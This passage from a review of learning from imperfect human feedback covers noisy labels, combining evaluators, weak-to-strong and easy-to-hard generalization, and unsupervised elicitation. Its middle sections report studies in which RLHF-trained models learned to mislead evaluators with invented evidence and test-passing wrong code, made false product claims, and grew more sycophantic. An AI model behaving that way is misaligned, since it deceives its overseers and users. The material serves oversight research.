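They then simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent made a random move half the time, labels that assumed perfect control gave an average return of −8.45, while labels that assumed the correct error rate gave −7.36. Overestimating the error rate also lowered the return. For an agent with perfect control, it fell from 7.92 to 3.47 when the labels assumed random moves half the time. But when the agent made random moves 10 percent of the time, labels that assumed perfect control did better than labels that assumed the correct rate.

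Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people by asking participants to compare pairs of driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. One group had first watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen no introductory video. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious option more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group).

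The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers participants gave with extremely high confidence. The result still gives developers a reason to show evaluators representative examples of what the current policy can do, including its failures.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this subject, which tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes a model's errors harder for people to find. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming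 task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They did this to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

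| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They put no less effort into judging the trained models' outputs, using the full three minutes in both conditions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test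 the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They reviewed the code and found that the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which omitted the information needed to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received the question and the argument but none of the story. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answer reliably, so training could reward little except persuasion.

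Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent. When they brought back the missing information problem but kept their other changes, accuracy was close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this and similar limits explained most of the effect.

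The original researchers replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it.

Given the critique, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which the reward model has the information it needs. It is better evidence about cases where evaluators can't see the difference that matters. The disputed set-up resembles such a case because the reward model's attention multiplier for correctness was close to zero. The human error rates still show that people with some relevant experience can become worse at judging a model after it is trained.

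*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later supported the concern in a different setting, where a shopping assistant had information about product features but the customer could see only prices. Training for immediate customer satisfaction increased false or unsupported claims that a product had the feature the customer wanted. Such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when it had information that the feature was missing.

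Training seems to have changed what the assistant reported more than what it could work out, since its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested it still had a good estimate of the truth. The experiment used small models, and an AI judge classified the claims. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish customer satisfaction from the judgement of a hired evaluator. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but are less certain how often evaluator feedback does.

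### From a blind spot to a systematic error

An evaluator's blind spot pushes a policy towards errors only when those errors also make answers look better to the evaluator. For example, a made-up statistic can make an argument look better supported, which can earn it a higher reward from evaluators who never notice whether statistics are real. If made-up statistics brought no advantage, answers with and without them would earn the same reward from these evaluators on average.

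In Xing's terms, suppose the false statistic lowers true quality by 3 with a multiplier of 0.05, while the more impressive argument raises it by 0.5 with a multiplier of 1. The answer is worse by 2.5, but the log-odds in its favour are (0.05 × −3) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.35. Evaluators therefore prefer it 59 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.35 higher than an honest answer.

Training can turn that modest preference into a habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its result applies to any behaviour. As in the derivation of direct preference optimization, the best policy weights each answer's original probability by e^(k·r), where r is the reward, k is 1/β, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty therefore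 means a larger k.

If 10 percent of answers contained made-up statistics before training, a reward advantage of 0.35 raises that share to 39 percent at k = 5 and 79 percent at k = 10. Evaluators still pick the flawed answer only 59 percent of the time.

Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has the same effect without further training. If a made-up statistic always makes an answer score higher than otherwise equal answers, the best of 16 will contain one 81 percent of the time.

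Shapira and colleagues show that when k is small, a behaviour becomes more common if it earns a higher reward on average. At higher k, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every sound answer scores 1, while flawed answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 one time in ten. Flawed answers average 0.5, and at k = 0.1 their share falls slightly below 10 percent. At k = 1 it rises to 39 percent, because training favours the few flawed answers that score 5. A developer who checks only average rewards, or who tests the policy early in training, could miss this increase.

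Training also can't amplify an error that the starting model never makes, and moderate training pressure only slightly changes how often a very rare error occurs. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found that agreeing with a false belief received a higher reward, and the difference in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply such a penalty, the developer has to detect the behaviour being penalised. This is feasible when an answer agrees with a statement known to be false, but much harder when it contains a made-up statistic that no evaluator has time to check.

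## Combining evaluators of unequal or narrow expertise

A developer who can't find one fully competent evaluator may be able to combine several weaker ones. The simplest way is a majority vote, which works well when evaluators are about equally good and make unrelated mistakes. When they are unequal, a vote can be less accurate than the best evaluator alone.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

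Suppose an expert prefers the better answer 90 percent of the time, two colleagues each do so 60 percent of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is right if both colleagues are right (36 percent of the time), or if the expert and exactly one colleague are right (0.48 × 0.9 = 43 percent). That adds up to 79 percent, so the developer would do better to rely on the expert alone.

Voting also uses up evaluators' time. In the running example, if three people voted on every pair, they would cover 66 pairs instead of 200. By the measure used earlier for inconsistent labels, those 66 verdicts would be equivalent to about 23 error-free comparisons. If the expert had time to judge all 200 pairs alone, those labels would be equivalent to 128.

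A weighted vote avoids the loss of accuracy. Assume that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. A vote for A by someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

log-odds that A is better = Σ vᵢ · log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here vᵢ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. The expert's weight is 2.20 and each colleague's is 0.41, so six such colleagues would have to agree to overrule the expert. Two colleagues can overrule the expert only if each is right more than 75 percent of the time. The colleagues' votes still help show how confident to be in the expert's verdict, which is 95 percent likely to be right when both colleagues agree with it and 80 percent likely when both disagree.

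### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

These weights require each person's accuracy, which the developer usually doesn't know. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates it from the pattern of agreement. If two evaluators err independently and agree on a share a of the pairs, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three evaluators, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. In the example, the expert agrees with each colleague on 58 percent of pairs, and the colleagues agree with each other on 52 percent. Solving the equations recovers accuracies of 90 percent for the expert and 60 percent for each colleague, even though nobody has said which answers were right.

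The full method refines its estimates over repeated rounds, so it can handle more people, more than two labels and missing votes. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdicts. It then estimates how often each person chose each label when a given answer was right, uses those rates to revise the probable answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the final estimates may not be the best possible fit.

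Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this to preference data with three labels: A, B or a tie. They also weighted each pair by how consistent its votes were, because standard methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. If the evaluators are equally reliable, a 3-to-2 vote gets a consistency score of 0.03 and a 5-to-0 vote gets 1. The resulting weight never falls below one half, so contested pairs still have considerable influence. They report better results than standard training, but giving contested pairs less weight is risky when errors are hard to see, because a 3-to-2 vote can mean that only two people noticed an error such as a wrong dose.

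### What the method needs

The Dawid–Skene method needs several people to judge the same items. With 66 shared pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 6 percentage points, while the colleagues' agreement rate differs from chance by only 2 points. Measuring that difference with any confidence would take about 2,500 shared pairs.

The method also requires the evaluators' errors to be independent. Suppose the two colleagues trained together and always make the same mistakes. They agree with each other on every pair, and each still agrees with the expert on 58 percent. The equations then give the colleagues an accuracy of 100 percent and the expert 58 percent, so the weighted vote follows the colleagues every time. Shared teachers and guidelines make this kind of overlap likely in a field with few specialists, and even evaluators with no connection to each other can miss the same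 well-hidden flaw.

Finally, the method has to assume that most evaluators are right more often than wrong, because accuracies of 10, 40 and 40 percent would produce the same agreement rates as 90, 60 and 60 percent.

A developer doesn't need shared items if something else links the judgements. Crowd-BT, one of the earlier methods that *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews, estimates the Bradley–Terry rewards and each person's competence together. An item has the same reward in every pair, so the method can check a person's votes against votes on other pairs.

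### Learning reliability along with the model

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use the language model itself as the link. Their method gives each evaluator i an expertise value βᵢ between 0 and 1 and assumes that

P(label) = βᵢ · (model's probability for that label) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

where K is the number of possible labels. At β = 0 the evaluator is guessing, and at β = 1 their labels follow the model's predictions. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together, using only the labels and a record of who gave them. If someone's labels keep contradicting what the model has learned from everyone else, their β falls and their labels affect training less. This works even when every item has a single label, a case in which majority voting and Dawid–Skene have nothing to combine.

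The main tests used four sets of texts that real people had labelled, for example as toxic or not. The table shows accuracy in percent for a model with 250 million parameters.

| Dataset | One label per item: raw labels | One label per item: REALM | All labels: raw | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
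| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM did best in all 12 tests on the first three datasets, including those with a larger model, and beat the strongest alternative by 2.9 points on average. On WikiToxicity, majority voting did worse than training on the raw labels. When unreliable labellers outnumber reliable ones, majority voting discards many correct labels that the raw data keeps. On GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality did the labelling, REALM made almost no difference.

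The first three results probably overstate what a developer would gain in practice, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each training set only from the evaluators who agreed least and most with the known answers, leaving out those in the middle, who are harder to tell apart.

Another simulation used one evaluator who was right 90 percent of the time and two who were right 10 percent of the time. When all three labelled every question, Dawid–Skene did worse than raw labels on all five datasets because it gave too much weight to the two unreliable evaluators. On one four-choice dataset, it reached 19 percent accuracy, compared with 45 percent for raw labels and 57 percent for REALM. REALM was probably less misled by the majority because a pretrained model already contains some information about the right answers. The test is severe, though, because an evaluator who is right 10 percent of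 the time does worse than guessing.

One simulation divided 450 medical questions among the same three evaluators, which is close to the scale expected when experts are scarce. REALM raised accuracy from 41 to 52 percent, compared with 61 percent when the labels were perfect.

Pairwise comparisons are harder for REALM because they have only two labels, which makes a weak evaluator difficult to distinguish from an uncertain model. On a two-choice task, REALM ranked the evaluators correctly but gave the one who was right 90 percent of the time an expertise value of only 0.28. It still improved accuracy on WikiAttack and SentPolarity, which also have two labels, so the estimates can be useful for weighting labels even when they are poor measures of evaluators' accuracy. REALM also gives each person one value per task, so a cardiologist who is excellent on heart disease and poor on skin disease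 gets an average of the two.

### When evaluators want different things

All these methods treat disagreement as error, but evaluators may disagree because they belong to groups with different preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous pairwise votes can't distinguish error from different preferences. For example, an even split between A and B has at least three possible explanations.

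| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first case calls for averaging, the second perhaps for a separate model for each group, and the third for a better question. If the developer has only anonymous forced choices, all three cases produce the same data, and collecting more of it won't show which case applies. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the second case from the others, and a "no preference" option identifies the third.

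These additions can require many votes. The paper's guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary votes and 15,000 repeated ones to classify a single pair with 95 percent confidence when its true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. Saravanan and colleagues needed far fewer in simulations, with 512 ordinary votes per pair and at most 64 of each other kind. Even that is more than a developer with 200 comparisons can use on one pair.

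Repeated judgments show how much disagreement is stable, but not how each person's preferences between pairs combine into a ranking. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer looking for an acceptable compromise would need to know which population they had. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi reports a more general result that identifying hidden types of evaluator requires rankings of three or more answers.

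Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly people feel. If 60 percent slightly prefer A and 40 percent strongly prefer B, B may have the higher average reward even though more people vote for A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization therefore follows the Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often it beats the others, instead of maximizing average reward across users.

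### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes each available expert understands only part of the problem. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements, which they call complementary labels.

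Their protocol applies to questions with K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the answer, while a "no" rules out one option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

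The developer then counts how often the AI system's answers avoid the excluded option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1), because it is one of K − 1 wrong options. If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of answers that avoid the excluded option, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and 90 percent of answers avoiding the excluded one, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 percent.

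An exclusion gives less information than a full label. To match the precision of n full labels, the developer needs n · (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70 percent accuracy, it takes 386 exclusions to match 100 full labels. With 16 options and 20 percent accuracy, it takes 7,100.

The protocol also produces some full labels, since one in K specialists will say "yes". If the 400 specialist hours in the running example cover 400 one-hour questions with four options each, the developer can expect about 100 full labels and 300 exclusions. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the full labels and the exclusions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. At 70 percent accuracy, the combined standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, the same as 178 full labels would give, although no specialist could have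 answered every question alone.

### If specialists exclude the wrong option

The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. A 2-point bias in the avoidance rate therefore becomes a 6-point error in accuracy with four options and a 30-point error with 16.

A fairly small error rate among specialists is enough to cause this. Suppose they wrongly say "no" to 10 percent of the cases that belong to their field. Of 400 questions, 100 go to the right specialist, who wrongly excludes the correct answer on 10 of them. If the AI system is as accurate on those 10 questions as on the rest, the avoidance rate falls from 90 to 88 percent and the estimated accuracy from 70 to 64 percent. The estimate falls to 61 percent if the system gets all 10 right, and rises to 71 percent if it gets all 10 wrong because they are hard for everyone.

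Specialists may also decline to answer when they are unsure. The answers they still rule out are then mostly obviously wrong, and the AI system is likely to avoid those too, so its accuracy looks too high. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to variants of the method that allow for some of these problems.

A developer could test the assumption by giving specialists some cases with known answers from their own field. If none of 30 cases is wrongly excluded, the true error rate could still be close to 10 percent, so the test cannot rule out a bias of about 6 points.

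### Results in medicine, finance and agent design

No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from answer keys, so every exclusion was correct. The experiments therefore tested the statistics but not how well real specialists would perform.

In the medical test, a model had to sort paper abstracts by type of disease. In the finance test, it had to use a Japanese company's financial report to identify which of 16 industries the company belonged to. The table gives the estimated accuracy in percent, with the average standard deviation within a run in brackets.

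| Test | Full labels only | Exclusions only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 (1.0) | 68.8 (1.1) | 69.7 (0.7) |
| Finance, 496 reports | 19.4 (7.1) | 10.8 (16.5) | 18.0 (6.5) |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 21.7 (2.9) | 26.6 (5.9) | 22.6 (2.6) |

Exclusions were nearly as precise as full labels in the medical test, where combining the two reduced uncertainty by about a quarter. Exclusions added little in finance, even with 15 for every full label, because there were many options and the model was usually wrong.

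Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to improve AI agents. They ran ADAS and AFlow, two programs that automatically search for better workflows (arrangements of prompts and model calls). These programs normally score each workflow by its accuracy on questions with known answers, but Yin and colleagues scored workflows by exclusions instead. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

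This supports the idea that exclusions can guide improvement, but the comparison slightly favours the method because Yin and colleagues tried both the raw avoidance rate and the corrected accuracy as scores and reported whichever did better. The two scores always rank workflows in the same order on the same exclusions, so any difference in their results came from chance or from how the search programs use the size of a score.

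The method needs a question with at least three separate answers, each in some evaluator's field. Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging, where each engineer can confirm that a fault isn't in their component. The method adds nothing to a pairwise comparison, since ruling out one of two answers already settles the question.

### How medical and legal datasets settle disagreements

Researchers who publish expert preference data usually have to turn conflicting judgements into one label per pair. For *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three general practitioners compared pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images, and a majority vote settled uncertain cases. As a check, the paper reports that at least two doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases. But when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, even if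 all three are guessing. The rate at which all three agreed is more informative, because guessing would produce unanimous agreement only a quarter of the time.

A single label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If each doctor is right 80 percent of the time and they err independently, a 3-to-0 verdict is 98 percent likely to be right and a 2-to-1 verdict is 80 percent likely to be. The three doctors were generalists judging questions on 13 organ systems, so they may have shared some blind spots. Keeping each vote with a code for the doctor who cast it would let a developer weight the votes later or send the 2-to-1 cases to a specialist.

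*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes only pairs of legal answers on which an automatic scorer and a human annotator agreed. The scorer picked the better answer, and the annotator checked the choice. This filter makes the 1,331 remaining labels more reliable, but it removes the cases in which a person would have corrected the scorer, where an expert label is most useful. A reward model's accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates its accuracy on ordinary legal work.

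In a double-blind check of 5 percent of the pairs, two people agreed on 79 percent overall and 65 percent for legal analysis, though the legal analysis figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs. The best model tested matched 87 percent of the benchmark's labels. When a model agrees with the labels more often than two people agree with each other, it is hard to tell whether a higher score means better legal judgement.

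A detailed checklist can prevent some disagreements. For *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians independently checked 795 samples against criteria written for each question. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.88. But an AI model had drafted the criteria, with physicians correcting samples of its work, and a fixed rule turned the results into preferences. The rule always prefers the answer with fewer safety violations and considers medical quality only when the violations are equal. Physicians could therefore agree on every checklist item and still disagree about which answer they would give a patient.

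## A few expert labels, many cheap labels, or none

A developer with too few expert labels can add weak labels, ask experts only about cases they can judge reliably, or have a pretrained model produce labels itself. All three options rely on the idea that a model trained on a huge amount of text may already represent the difference the developer cares about, such as the difference between good and bad medical advice. If so, the labels only have to identify that difference.

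### Eliciting and teaching

Researchers call this eliciting a capability, as opposed to teaching a new one. Suppose a model already represents 1,000 distinctions, such as accurate or inaccurate and polite or rude, any of which could be the intended one. An error-free yes-or-no label can rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so ten well-chosen labels could be enough. If 20 percent of labels are wrong, each provides at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, and the number of labels needed rises to about 36. That is still far fewer than the developer would need to set thousands of weights from scratch.

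Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. A model's loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that label, so a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions loses 1 bit each time. The excess description length is

EDL = Σ (loss on each label just before training on it − final loss on new examples)

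Suppose two models start at 50 percent accuracy, and training lowers each one's loss from 1 bit per label to 0.3. The first model needs five labels, so its loss above 0.3 bits, summed over those labels, is at most 3.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over 5,000 labels, and the same sum is about 1,750 bits. The small sum suggests that training elicited an ability the model already had, and the large one suggests that training taught a new ability. Both models would score the same on a test before training, so a developer can't use such a test to tell how many labels a task will need.

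When a model already has the relevant knowledge, very little training can be enough to elicit it. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits in a single example often produced a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. Some early improvement can come from learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from gaining a capability, so a sharp rise after the first ten labels doesn't prove that the model already had the relevant expertise.

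### Weak labels and strong models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether elicitation works when the labels contain many mistakes. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. The small model stood in for human evaluators who can't fully judge a more capable system.

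The large models consistently did better than the small models that supervised them. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. An extra training term that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. But the results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task closest to training from human feedback, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

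Whether a strong model can become more accurate than its training labels depends on the pattern of errors in them. Suppose weak evaluators pick the right answer 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are scattered, correctness may predict their labels better than anything else the model represents, so the model can learn correctness and outperform the evaluators. But if they always pick the more confident answer, and that answer is right 70 percent of the time, confidence predicts every label, and the model will probably learn to favour confident answers.

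Burns and colleagues worried that their set-up made the problem too easy. Future models will probably represent human judgement very well, which could make it easy for them to learn what an evaluator would say instead of what is true. Pretraining text also contains many examples of people doing the tasks in the study correctly, but it may not contain many for tasks beyond human ability.

Later theory partly supports this. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of learning, that weak-to-strong generalization requires pretraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the quality of the weak labels limits the strong model's performance, and that training on them for too long makes the strong model copy their errors.

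AI agents have since found much better methods on one small benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days, and that Claude agents reached 97 percent after five more days, for about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents could also use an evaluation server, which a developer without experts would lack because measuring the performance gap recovered requires correct answers.

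### How to divide a labelling budget

Burns and colleagues used only weak labels, but a developer can usually afford a few expert labels too. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide a budget between the two. They assumed that an expert label costs ten times as much as a weak one, and used $1 and $0.10 as units. The weak labels came from a small model, and the expert labels came from the answer keys of standard language tests. They then trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the weak labels and then on the expert ones.

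The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64:** buy only weak labels. There isn't enough money to train the model fully even on these, and ten weak labels help more than one expert label.
- **From $256 to $512:** buy both. A large batch of weak labels takes the model most of the way, after which expert labels add more per dollar.
- **From $1,024:** buy only expert labels, because there are enough of them to train the model without help.

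The next table gives the average accuracy in percent on three of the tasks, with the best mix for each budget. In the third column, every prompt also included two examples with weak labels.

| Budget | Weak labels, then expert labels | With two examples in the prompt | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 | 63 | 100% |
| $65 | 70 | 75 | 100% |
| $257 | 77 | 77 | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82 | 84 | 30% |
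| $4,097 | 87 | 88 | 0% |

The last column shows the share of labels, not of money. At $257, a 90 percent share means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 expert ones, which splits the budget almost equally. At $1,025, the weak labels take about 4 percent of the budget, so leaving them out would probably change little. Choosing the expert labels by active selection raised accuracy at $257 from 77 to 79 percent, a difference within the variation between runs.

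By these thresholds, the 400 specialist hours in the running example fall in the middle range. If each expert label takes an hour, splitting the budget evenly would yield 200 expert labels and 2,000 weak ones. This split is a starting point, since the thresholds come from simple classification tasks and one fairly small model. The weak labels also came from a model trained on 8,000 correct labels for the same task, so their errors may differ from those of hurried or unqualified people. Mixing helped less when the weak labels were more accurate, because weak labels alone then did better.

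Larger models needed fewer labels. In a test based on exam questions, 256 expert labels were enough to elicit most of what a 70-billion-parameter model could do, while even 1,024 didn't reliably elicit the abilities of the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent accuracy with ten labels, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o mini had already received other training that may have made the task easy.

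If the trend holds, it begins to answer Shlegeris's open question of whether to collect fewer, more careful labels. A developer with a very capable model should lean towards expert labels even on a small budget, because a few hundred may be enough and weak labels could teach the model the evaluators' mistakes.

### Training on easy cases to judge hard ones

Experts may be unable to judge the hardest outputs, however much they are paid. They can still label easier ones reliably, and the developer can hope that a grader trained on those labels will also work on the hard ones.

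In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They used solutions and labels only for levels 1 to 3, and treated levels 4 and 5 as problems nobody could grade. They trained a reward model to judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Judging steps helps because a hard problem often consists of many steps that also appear in easier ones.

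The reward model then graded attempts at problems of every level. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores solved 34.0 percent of the test problems. The same base model solved at most 31.4 percent after ordinary training on worked solutions from all five levels. With a 34-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues generated 1,024 solutions to each problem and weighted the vote between answers by the reward model's scores. This solved 52.5 percent of the problems, against at most 46.0 percent for an unweighted vote among 256 solutions from a model trained on the same easy problems. The reward model therefore remained useful on problems harder than any in its training data.

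Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from how thousands of language models had done on it, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two rewards. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the gap grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training.

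These results conflict less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, while Sun and colleagues got their best results by training a model to grade answers. The step from level 3 to level 4 may also be small, and Kordi and colleagues would expect a small step to work better than a large one.

They also found that human and model difficulty barely match, which is more troubling for a developer. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. The cases that are easy for experts may therefore not be the ones that are easy for the model. Measuring model difficulty directly requires correct answers, which are missing for the outputs experts can't judge. A sensible precaution is to collect expert labels at several levels of difficulty, up to the hardest that experts can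 judge reliably, and check whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most radical option is to use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The developer supplies only unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", and the algorithm marks each one true or false.

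The main part of its score is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(label i | claim i and all other labelled claims)

The sum is high if the labels follow one pattern that the model can recognise, such as mathematical correctness. But marking every claim true is also a very predictable pattern. To prevent this, the algorithm applies simple rules of logical consistency. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

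score = α · mutual predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance, usually between 20 and 50. The search for a high score works as follows.

1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
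5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2 until the claims have labels, then fine-tune the model on the result.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its random starting labels. With the published settings, the algorithm accepts a 5-point drop 61 percent of the time at the first step and about 2 percent by the thousandth.

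Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair consists of the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse claim. The other pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. A consistent labelling must mark one claim in each pair as true, but it could mark lying and cheating as the harmless options. The algorithm avoids that labelling only because the pretrained model assigns it a lower probability, so the method depends on what the model already associates with the word "harmless".

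### What it achieved

The table shows accuracy (%) using correct labels, labels from GPT-4o and labels from ICM. The last task had no answer key for training, so its entry in the first column uses one ordinary human label per pair.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
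| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

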